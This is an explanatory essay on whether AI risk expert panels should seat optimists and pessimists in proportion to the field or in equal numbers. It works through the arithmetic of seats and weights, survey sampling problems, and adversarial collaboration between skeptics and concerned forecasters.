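# Proportional or equal seats for optimists and pessimists on AI risk panels

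## The choice an organiser faces

An AI risk panel is a group of experts whom an organiser brings together to judge how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause serious harm. Most panels use expert elicitation, a structured way to collect experts' judgments, usually as probabilities, when there is too little data to settle a question. The method predates concern about AI. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviewed 45 panels on subjects including nuclear safety, volcanoes and campylobacter in chickens.

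Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Optimists think the probability is low and pessimists think it is high; some studies call these groups "skeptics" and "concerned". When estimates cluster into two camps that are far apart, anyone who sets up a panel has to decide how many members to take from each. The organiser can match the proportions of the field, seat equal numbers from each camp, or ignore headcounts and look for every view that stands up to scrutiny. This choice can affect the panel's discussion, the estimate it publishes and how much outsiders trust it.

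### What panels answer, and for whom

In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a typical question: how probable is it that future advances in AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power? *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. At least half of them answered 5% or less, and a minority with much higher estimates pulled the mean to more than three times the median.

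Other organisers keep a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy, who answer new questions every month. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on short-range questions, answer alongside them. In spring 2026 the organisers asked how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

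A Delphi study adds feedback between members, who answer anonymously, read their peers' reasoning, and revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this procedure to ask 272 experts how severe the harm from each of many AI risks would be over five years, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

The people who use such answers include government officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) have the same audience in mind for AI forecasts generally in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. A few percentage points matter a good deal to some of these readers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a trade-press report on the Delphi study, many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable",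 which would normally trigger mandatory mitigation.

Who answers can matter more than anything else about the exercise. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a close variant of Grace's question, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend and was not an expert panel. Self-selection does not fully explain the difference between this result and Grace's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also points to changes in the wording and answer format, and to more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. Still, the two averages alone would give a reader very different impressions of the danger.

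A panel that deliberates has limited room, so its organiser can't invite everyone and sort the answers later. On a panel of ten, each seat given to one view leaves one fewer for the others. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also complained that few people know both AI development and the fields in which AI might do damage, that experts are scarce overall, and that elicitation is expensive.

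### Three ways to fill the seats

A proportional panel gives each camp the same share of seats as it has of the wider field. If four in five experts are optimists, four in five panel members are too. Cooke and Goossens call the aim a census, since the organiser wants to survey the distribution of views across an expert community.

A balanced panel gives rival camps equal numbers of seats, whatever their size in the field. Cooke and Goossens describe a similar approach called "political consensus", in which the organiser draws the same number of experts from each stakeholder group and weights them equally, so that every group has equal influence on the result. The European Union and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed this reasoning when they chose panels for their studies of the consequences of nuclear accidents. The parallel with AI is imperfect because a stakeholder group exists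 before anyone asks the question, whereas an organiser identifies optimists and pessimists by their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2023, when it recruited 11 AI skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI for a joint study.

An organiser can instead aim for coverage, an idea from earthquake engineering. In the 1980s, two large studies used expert judgment to estimate the seismic hazard at nuclear facilities in the central and eastern United States. The results differed significantly, both among the experts within each study and between the two studies' averages. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) trace to that episode the process drawn up by the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Those who follow it try to capture the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations,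 which are readings of the evidence that survive technical challenge, regardless of how many experts hold them.

M. Granger Morgan, who has run elicitations on climate change and nuclear reactor costs, recruits in a similar way. He writes in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that the organiser usually wants to learn the range of responsible judgments, rather than get a statistically representative sample as a pollster would, and so must take care to include people from every major perspective. Such a panel has a place for a view with only one competent defender, but it doesn't need even four places for forty experts who share a view for the same reasons.

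Each design requires the organiser to know something different. To fill a proportional panel, the organiser needs some idea of how opinion in the field divides. A balanced panel requires only a dividing line between the two camps, but somebody has to draw it, and people with middling estimates may end up with no seat. An organiser who wants coverage doesn't need a head count but does need someone competent to judge which interpretations are defensible, which is difficult on a contested subject.

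### Seats and weights

Much of the dispute over these designs confuses seats with weights, which an organiser can set separately. A seat is a place in the discussion, and a weight is the share that an estimate has in the combined result. If the organiser of a ten-person panel takes a plain average, each member's estimate has a weight of one tenth, so the distinction is hard to see. It becomes clear when some members' estimates get more weight than others.

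Cooke and Goossens quote an example from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Recommendations for PSHA*, the 1997 guidance on probabilistic seismic hazard analysis that introduced the SSHAC process. One member of a panel of five is an outlier. If the aim is to represent the whole expert community, the organiser "might properly assign a weight" of 1/100 to that member's position, rather than 1/5. The outlier would remain a full member of the panel but have almost no effect on the combined result.

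Murphy and colleagues also separate the two, for a more routine reason. Policy specialists made up about 21% of their initial list of suitable experts but 34% of the participants in their count by community, while people from the AI industry made up 32% of the list and only 20% of the participants. They could not make more industry staff take part, so they reweighted the answers to match the list. Their headline conclusions stayed the same, which is reassuring about this panel, but an organiser can infer little from it about weighting optimists and pessimists, who differ by definition. The four communities on this panel are professional groups whose forecasts hardly differ, so shifting weight among them changes the result very little.

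A small example shows how much can turn on this. Suppose that a field splits 80 to 20, that every optimist puts the risk at 1%, and that every pessimist puts it at 20%. An organiser who seats ten people in proportion gets eight optimists and two pessimists, and their average is

(8 × 1% + 2 × 20%) ÷ 10 = 4.8%.

With five from each camp the average is

(5 × 1% + 5 × 20%) ÷ 10 = 10.5%.

Replacing the proportional panel with the balanced one more than doubles the published risk without anyone changing their mind. Each seat moved from an optimist to a pessimist adds 1.9 percentage points, and moving three seats accounts for the whole difference. The organiser could have calculated both figures before the panel met. If the question were about a catastrophe within five years, the balanced panel's figure would be above the 10% threshold for intolerable risk used in many frameworks, and the proportional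 panel's would be below it.

Weighting the answers can cancel the effect of seat allocation on the average. If each optimist on the balanced panel counts for 16% of the result and each pessimist for 4%, the optimists together have 80% of the weight, which matches their share of the field, and the average returns to 4.8%. Weights can also give the proportional panel the same average as the balanced one.

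| Seats (optimists to pessimists) | Each member counts equally | Each camp counts by its size in the field | Each camp counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 2 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 10.5% |
| 5 to 5 | 10.5% | 4.8% | 10.5% |

The split of seats affects the panel's estimate only in the column where each member counts equally. If someone objects that a balanced panel gives a minority's estimate too much influence, the organiser can therefore change the weights and keep the same members. Reweighting can't answer the objection that two pessimists among eight optimists won't get a proper hearing, because that objection is about the seats. The example also assumes that discussion doesn't change members' estimates. If it does, the mix of members can affect the result by shifting those estimates, and the organiser can't undo that afterwards by recalculating the average.

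Using a plain average is also a choice, since other pooling rules give other figures (the median of the 8-to-2 panel is 1%). Morgan usually prefers not to combine experts' judgments, and warns that when experts work from very different models, the combined distribution may not adequately represent anyone's judgment. That is true of both panels in the example, since no member believes the panel's average of 4.8% or 10.5%. An organiser who wanted to cover both views could publish 1% and 20% side by side, with the argument for each.

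### Three jobs for a panel

Whether 4.8% or 10.5% is the better answer depends on what the organiser wanted to learn. A panel may be meant to report what the field thinks, estimate the risk, or expose the reasons for disagreement, and the best design may differ for each purpose.

A report on what the field thinks describes people's opinions, so it can be accurate even if the field is wrong about AI. In the example, the field's average estimate is 4.8%, so reporting it as 10.5% would be a mistake. A fuller report would also include the split between the four in five experts who say 1% and the one in five who says 20%.

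An estimate of the risk is a claim about the world, so a view's popularity matters only as far as it is evidence that the view is true. Cooke and Goossens set a demanding standard for combining estimates, which they call rational consensus. It requires the group to commit to a method before anyone knows the result. Their preferred method scores each expert on seed questions, which come from the expert's own field and have answers that the organiser knows or will learn. Experts who score well get more weight, whichever camp they belong to. Where no suitable seed questions exist, they say, the analyst should fall back on a census or a political consensus.

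AI may well be such a case, because nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts have no track record on the arrival of human-level AI, and that skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to unprecedented events. Morgan suggests more generally that experts are less likely to have real predictive power the more an outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. Murphy and colleagues plan to study how members' accuracy on near-term AI questions relates to their long-run forecasts, and those near-term questions would serve as rough seed questions. Until that work produces usable results, an organiser who wants an estimate has to base the weights on something else, and the relative size of the camps is one of the few options.

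The remaining job is to find out why the experts disagree. "Structured disagreement matters more than consensus," Sarma and colleagues write, because decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, theoretical models or values. Written explanations can show this in a way an average can't. In those from the 2026 survey on catastrophic risk, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the danger, because it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. An official can then ask, for instance, how quickly governments have tightened the rules after earlier industrial accidents. For this purpose it matters little whether ten optimists or a hundred make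 the argument about smaller disasters, as long as somebody makes it well and somebody on the other side answers it.

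## The case for mirroring the field, and the difficulty of knowing what the field thinks

A proportional panel works like a small opinion poll. If an organiser lists every expert in a field and fills the panel by lottery, the average of the panel's estimates will rarely equal the field's average exactly, but it will be unbiased, meaning that it has no tendency to be too high or too low. Its typical error, called the standard error, is about σ ÷ √n for a panel of n people, where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual estimates in the field spread. A panel four times as large therefore has about half the error. This is the reasoning behind Cooke and Goossens's census, and behind the wish in the 1997 seismic guidance to represent a whole expert community.

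### Why the organiser can't tilt the result

A lottery also takes a decision out of the organiser's hands. To see why that matters, suppose that 60% of a field puts the risk at 1%, 30% puts it at 5%, and 10% puts it at 50%. The field's average is

0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 7.1%.

The field has three groups, so an organiser who wants equal seats for optimists and pessimists must choose where to divide them. If everyone at 5% or above counts as a pessimist, the optimists average 1% and the pessimists 16.25%, and equal seats give a result of about 8.6%. If only the people at 50% count as pessimists, the optimists average 2.3% and the result is about 26.2%. Moving the line roughly triples the published risk, even though the experts and the rule of equal seats stay the same. A proportional panel of ten has six members at 1%, three at 5% and one at 50%, and averages 7.1% wherever the line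 is drawn.

Even honest organisers will draw the line between optimists and pessimists in different places, depending on whether they find a 5% chance of catastrophe alarming or tolerable. Outsiders can't tell whether an organiser chose the line to favour one side. An organiser who uses a lottery can publish the list of candidates and the method of drawing names before anyone gives an estimate, so critics can check both.

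These are reasons to trust the panel as a measure of the field's opinion, whether or not that opinion is right.

### The luck of the draw

Lotteries do badly by minorities when the panel is small. If 10% of a field holds a view, each seat has a 90% chance of going to someone who doesn't hold it. The chance that a panel of twelve has nobody who holds it is

0.9¹² ≈ 28%.

The chance of exactly one such member is 12 × 0.1 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 38%. So 66% of the time the panel has at most one person to represent a view held by one expert in ten. An organiser who wants a 95% chance of at least one such member needs a panel of 29. For the same chance of at least two, the panel needs 46 members, which is more people than can easily hold one conversation.

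Random selection is unbiased over many draws, but the organiser draws only one panel, so its average can also be far from the field's. In the earlier example, four in five experts say 1% and one in five says 20%, for an average of 4.8%. The standard deviation is 7.6 percentage points, so the average of a random panel of ten has a standard error of 2.4 points, half the size of the field's average. About one panel in nine has no pessimists and reports 1%. About one in eight has four or more and reports at least 8.6%.

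Quotas are the usual remedy. The organiser sorts the candidates by view, gives each camp its proportional number of seats, and draws names at random within each camp. In the example, every panel then has eight optimists and two pessimists and reports exactly 4.8%, because chance affected only the number of pessimists. Real camps contain some disagreement, so quotas reduce the effect of chance but don't remove it. Seats also have to be rounded to whole numbers, so a 10% minority entitled to 1.2 seats out of twelve gets either one or two.

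A variant avoids the dividing line. The organiser asks every candidate for an estimate, sorts the candidates from lowest to highest, splits them into twelve equal groups and draws one person from each. If the 10% minority are the people with the highest estimates, they fill the top group and part of the next, so the panel always has at least one of them and has two a fifth of the time. People with middling estimates also get their share of seats.

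Both methods depend on knowing how opinion in the field divides, and a mistake about this makes the result wrong. An organiser who assumes that 20% of the field are pessimists and sets quotas to match will report an average of 4.8%. The field's actual average is 2.9% if 10% are pessimists, and 8.6% if 40% are. Repeated panels with the same quotas will all give the same wrong figure, so the organiser won't see the variation between results that might have revealed the mistake.

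### Counting pessimists among AI researchers

The best-known survey of the field comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They paid participants, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. They gave randomly chosen groups different versions of some questions to test how much wording matters.

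Nearly all respondents answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100 percentage points among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The extremely bad outcome, for which the example was human extinction, got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Each respondent also answered one of three questions about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The most general of these had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

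The table shows the share of each group that an organiser could call pessimists, and how many of twelve seats that share would give them. Grace and colleagues report all the figures, including those from other teams' surveys.

| Who answered | Test for a pessimist | Share | Seats out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | At least 5% on an extremely bad outcome | 58% | 7 |
| AI authors, 2023 | At least 10% on an extremely bad outcome | 38% | 5 |
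| AI authors, 2022 | At least 10% on an extremely bad outcome | 48% | 6 |
| AI authors, 2023 | At least 10% on extinction or disempowerment | 47% | 6 |
| AI authors, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 41% | 5 |
| AI authors, 2023 | The same, through loss of control over AI | 51% | 6 |
| Computational linguists, 2022 | Agrees that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 4 |
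| Computer science professors, 2023 | Somewhat or extremely pessimistic about where AI will end up | 17% | 2 |

Raising the threshold from 5% to 10% moves two seats, because it cuts the pessimists' share of the same answers from 58% to 38%. The exact wording matters too, because people tend to give round numbers. The median was 5% and 58% answered 5% or more, so at least 8% of respondents must have answered exactly 5%. They would no longer count as pessimists if the organiser wrote "more than 5%" instead of "at least 5%".

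The share of pessimists depends on how the question is worded, in ways that are hard to defend. Extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, yet more respondents gave the narrower outcome a probability of at least 10%. The gap is small, and different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Still, an organiser who picked the narrower question would find slightly more pessimists.

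The label "optimist" is also ambiguous. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views. They would count as optimists on a panel about whether AI will do more good than harm, but might count as pessimists on a panel about extinction.

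### Who belongs to the field

The lower rows of the table differ in the questions asked as well as the people answering, so they don't isolate the effect of who was asked. A forecasting tournament held in 2022 gives a cleaner comparison, because several groups estimated the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. According to Grace and colleagues, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. There were only 15 specialists, and the uncertainty around their median runs from about 2% to 14%. Even so, the gap between superforecasters and either group of experts is wide.

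Nobody has an official list of people who understand the risk from AI. AI researchers know how the technology works, but the report on the 2023 survey notes that its respondents may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors involved. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, drew on specialists in AI risk and governance. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5%. This isn't comparable with the extinction figures, because the study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. Still, few people would expect a random group of AI authors to think about the question in the same way as risk specialists.

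There is a reasonable argument for each list. An organiser who favours AI authors can say that risk specialists chose their jobs partly because they were worried. One who favours risk specialists can reply that most AI authors have barely considered the matter, since only about one in ten of the 2023 respondents said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk also gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more, and the survey can't separate the two.

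This weakens the claim that a proportional panel stops the organiser from tilting the result. The organiser no longer chooses the sides but still chooses the list, which can shift the pessimists' share as much as a dividing line can. The proportional design does make the organiser's choice easier for outsiders to inspect, because critics can apply a rule such as "everyone who published at these six venues last year" themselves and argue with it.

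### The people who didn't answer

Even once the list of researchers is settled, a survey covers only those who reply. Of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted, 85% did not take part. Among respondents asked the general question, 47% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, which corresponds to about 7% of everyone contacted. Without further information about the nonrespondents, the true share could be anywhere from 7%, if they are all optimists, to 92%, if they are all pessimists.

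Some critics think the survey overstates the danger. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the survey to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat. Critics of that movement say its concern with speculative scenarios distracts from present harms such as discrimination. If people who share the movement's worries were more willing to answer the survey, they would push its figures up.

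Grace replies to this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so the extinction questions could not have influenced most people's decision to take part. Of those who started, 95% finished, so few optimists could have quit in annoyance. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined out of concern about AI, and their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

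This is a good defence of the median, which hardly moves when a small group of enthusiasts joins the sample. A proportional panel needs something more fragile, the share of people above a line. The enthusiasts can't distort even that very much. Suppose that all of the 10.3% with a particular interest in the subject gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, and that an organiser threw out every one of them. The pessimists' share would fall from 47% to

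(47 − 10.3) ÷ (100 − 10.3) ≈ 41%.

A milder tendency spread across the whole field could distort the results more. If researchers who see at least a 10% risk were twice as likely to reply as those who see less, their true share would be about 31%, and they would be due four seats out of twelve instead of six. Grace's evidence makes a tendency that strong unlikely for a survey with a vague invitation, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one. Some known distortions run the other way. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as researchers in general, and they gave higher estimates of the risk, so AI Impacts thinks a sample corrected for this would show slightly more concern.

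The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) shows that a twofold difference in willingness to take part is possible. Murphy and colleagues found ties to effective altruism among 14% of the people they invited and 28% of those who took part. Their broad definition included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk, so the label is a rough stand-in for pessimism about AI. When they reduced this group's weight to match the invitation list, the results hardly changed. But those results came from the panel's first three surveys, which dealt with AI's capabilities, adoption and social effects, and the adjustment might matter more on a question about catastrophe.

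### Whether there are two camps at all

Quotas by camp make sense only if AI experts fall into camps. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of how far 111 AI experts agreed with nine statements about advanced AI. Their answers formed two clusters of beliefs. Experts who see AI as a "controllable tool" are more likely to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and give more priority to safety research.

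The finding helps an organiser understand what the camps disagree about. It is less useful for allocating seats, because the clusters are made of beliefs and Field doesn't say how many people belong to each. He linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak, so many people could hold mixed views. His totals show that some do. Of his respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements.

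Field's survey also shows how easily a mailing list can affect the apparent size of a camp. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated scored 3.27 among academics, 3.57 among industry staff and 1.57 among AI safety researchers. The safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the sample, or around ten people, and most of them came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, where Field was based. A few dozen more emails to similar fellowships could have doubled the worried group without any change of opinion in the field.

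The similar forecasts of LEAP's four professional groups suggest that an organiser setting quotas cannot use broad professional categories, which are public, as a stand-in for views. Safety researchers do differ from others in Field's data, but they chose to work on the danger, so a quota for them is close to a quota for pessimists.

### How quickly the figures age

An organiser setting quotas in December 2026 would also want recent numbers. Those in the table are at least three years old, and the share of pessimists can shift substantially in less time. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the share of surveyed AI researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. Grace and colleagues widened their survey from two venues to six between those dates, but respondents from the original two had similar views to the rest, so the change of sample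 probably doesn't explain the fall.

The direction is surprising because, over the same period, the date by which respondents saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. Anyone who assumed that shorter timelines produce more pessimists would have adjusted the quotas the wrong way.

The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome looks steadier, at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but a different team surveyed authors from the same two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2019 and found a median of 2%. Either opinion dipped and recovered, or competent surveys of nearly the same people can produce medians that differ by more than a factor of two.

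More recent work hasn't replaced the 2023 survey. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called it the most recent large-scale expert survey. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed about 50% more researchers in 2025, but AI Impacts puts their response rate at 4%, and Murphy and colleagues note that O'Donovan's team didn't ask for forecasts. AI Impacts ran its own survey again in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 respondents as the human benchmark for the answers of 241 language models.

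The surveys from 2026 cover different questions or different groups of people. LEAP's spring forecasts are the closest to a current expert view, though they concern mass deaths rather than extinction. The median forecast was five times as high for rapid AI progress as for slow progress. Two panel members may therefore agree on both figures but fall into different camps on the overall risk, because one thinks rapid progress is likely and the other thinks it is unlikely. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was self-selected, so its answers can't replace a new survey of the field.

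### How two current panels chose their members

The organisers of LEAP and of the 2026 Delphi study faced these problems in practice, and neither group describes setting quotas by view.

Murphy and colleagues aimed for the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They found computer scientists through citation counts and highly rated conference papers, and economists through citations and an existing panel of prominent economists. They found industry staff through lists of contributors to leading models and employees of well-funded AI companies, and policy researchers through think tanks. They also added people from *TIME*'s lists of the 100 most influential people in AI. None of these criteria depends on a person's views about the risk. In this respect LEAP resembles a proportional panel without quotas. If willingness to take part were unrelated to people's views, its members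 would roughly mirror the list they were drawn from.

Taking part requires a lot of time, since the median expert spent 44 minutes on each monthly survey. After several rounds of expansion, the full list had about 4,000 people, of whom about 280 (around 7%) had completed at least one survey. That is about half the response rate of the 2023 survey. Staff of the leading AI laboratories were especially hard to recruit, making up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. The organisers also reweighted for ties to effective altruism, which was the closest they came to adjusting for views on risk.

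They did make one attempt to bring in disagreement. Anyone they invited could recommend other experts, and the form asked for two people the respondent expected largely to agree with and two they expected largely to disagree with. This produced 172 further invitations. The method takes little effort, reaches beyond a single circle of colleagues, and doesn't require anyone to define the camps. But it pushes the panel towards balance rather than proportionality, because if everyone follows the instructions, half the people named will be on the other side of some disagreement, however rare their view is in the field.

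The Delphi team recruited more openly. They emailed experts from a database of conference attendees and authors, asked participants to nominate colleagues, let people nominate themselves through a public form, and approached others through professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk. The team wanted variety in expertise, region and type of employer but only partly achieved it, since 79% of participants came from Europe or North America.

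The organisers could track responses only for the database and the nominations by colleagues. They invited 826 people through those routes, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 participants, two in five of the total, must have come through the public form or the team's networks, where nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. The organisers warn that experts who put themselves forward may be more concerned about AI than experts in general. They also asked people to rate only the risks they knew about, which may have raised the estimates further if specialists worry most about their own subject.

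Each panel recorded its members' views by asking them for estimates after they joined. That is too late to set quotas for the panel itself, but the estimates could help in choosing the next one. An organiser planning a weekend discussion of catastrophic risk for twelve people could sort LEAP's members by their spring 2026 estimates, divide the list into twelve groups and invite one person from each. The twelve would closely mirror LEAP, but how well they mirrored the field would still depend on the views of the people who never replied to LEAP's invitation.

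## The case for equal numbers from each camp

A panel that mirrors its field can leave a minority view with only one or two defenders. The other members' understanding of that view then depends on which arguments those people know and how well they present them. The case for expecting a catastrophe from AI draws on machine learning, biology, weapons technology, economics and politics, and so does the case against it. Two pessimists on a panel of ten are unlikely to know all these subjects well, so the eight optimists may hear and reject only a weak version of the argument. Two optimists on a panel of AI safety researchers would have the same problem.

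Equal numbers give each side enough people to divide the subject among themselves. Reweighting the estimates afterwards can't recover an argument that nobody made.

### Opponents for everyone

An equal split also produces the most pairs of opponents. A panel with *a* optimists and *b* pessimists has *a* × *b* such pairs. A panel of 22 therefore has 121 pairs if it is split 11 to 11, but 72 if it is split 18 to 4, which is close to the 80–20 split in the earlier example.

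The lopsided panel also puts a heavy load on the smaller camp. Suppose every member should have four private conversations with someone from the other side. The balanced panel needs 44 conversations. On the 18-to-4 panel, the optimists need 72, so each pessimist has to take part in 18. If the pessimists stop after four each, there are only 16 conversations, and at least two optimists never talk privately with a pessimist.

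A panel split 14 to 8 still has 112 pairs of one optimist and one pessimist, only nine fewer than an even split would give. The number of pairs is therefore a good reason to avoid a tiny minority but a weak reason to reject a moderately unequal panel.

Including several people from each camp also shows how much members of the same camp disagree. If a panel has only two pessimists and they give different reasons for their estimates, the organiser can't tell which reason is typical or whether other pessimists would reject both.

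### Adversarial collaboration

Two equal teams can still spend their time trying to win arguments against each other. Adversarial collaboration is designed to prevent this. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a forum post, credits the term to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) describe it as a way to resolve scientific conflicts by having researchers with clashing models jointly design studies to test their competing predictions.

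*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the usual steps in an adversarial collaboration. Each side first shows that it can describe the other's view fairly. The two sides then agree in advance what evidence would move each towards the other, often with a neutral umpire to enforce the rules. Agreeing in advance makes it harder for either side to explain away an unwelcome result.

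No experiment today can show what AI will do by 2100, so the members of a collaboration on AI risk look for "cruxes". These are questions that will be settled within a few years and whose answers would change someone's estimate of the long-run risk.

Even in sciences where experiments are possible, the method seldom converts anyone. When Isch and colleagues asked scientists who had taken part whether they or their adversaries had changed their beliefs, about 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated". One participant in this last group said the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. Such a result may disappoint an organiser who wants agreement, but it helps explain why experts disagree.

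### A gap that survived a tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute first brought the two sides together on AI in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Experts and superforecasters worked together on several threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons and biological risks, and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. Neither group persuaded the other much about AI. At the end, the median AI expert's probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the median superforecaster's. For an AI-caused catastrophe, a broader category, the median was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. Experts were more worried than superforecasters about every extinction risk in the tournament, but the difference was much larger for AI.

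Some readers blamed the format. Rosenberg and colleagues quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI and extinction. He doubted that they could absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these critics were right, more time and better advocates should have narrowed the gap between the camps.

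### Eleven against eleven

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a panel of 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" members. All the skeptics had put the probability of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament, and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to collaborate. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

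For the pessimists, the organisers sought people they expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. The organisers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.

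Every two weeks, each member had a one-hour video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls, started discussions on an online forum, and stepped in a few times when an exchange became combative. Members and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts. Members spent about an hour on each of four other questions.

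The two sides had equal seats, but the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned member 31. The organisers had asked for three to ten hours a week over eight weeks and paid by the hour. The skeptics had extra reading on the case for concern, and most of them attended three question sessions with outside experts on AI risk. If exposure to the other side's case were enough to change minds, the skeptics should have moved further than the concerned members.

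| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate, start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate, end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean estimate, start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean estimate, end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Lowest and highest, start | 0.0000001% and 3% | 4% and 65% |
| Lowest and highest, end | 0.0001% and 2% | 2.4% and 55% |

The skeptics' estimates hardly moved. Five skeptics raised theirs and four lowered theirs, while a sixth increase only corrected a typing error. Among the concerned members, six lowered their estimates and none raised them, which looks more like persuasion. But three of the six credited the response to AI from governments and the public, which grew quickly after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. There was no comparison group of equally worried people who never met the skeptics, so nobody can say how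 much of the change the news alone would have produced.

The skeptics' steadiness is partly a matter of arithmetic. If people's estimates are consistent, today's figure equals the average of the figures they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone who says 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of later saying 1% or more, because

10% × 1% = 0.1%.

A skeptic who expected to be persuaded would already have a higher estimate of the risk. So a small average shift among skeptics with low initial estimates doesn't show that they ignored what they heard.

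### What the panel learned about the disagreement

The stalemate persisted even though each camp understood the other's main arguments. At the end, the organisers asked all members for the three best arguments on each side, and the two camps' lists largely matched. For the skeptics, both camps listed the arguments that extinction would take many unlikely steps, that killing every last person is hard, and that the case for concern lacks real-world evidence. For the concerned side, both listed the arguments that AI is advancing fast, that nobody knows how to give AI systems reliably safe aims, and that competition makes developers careless.

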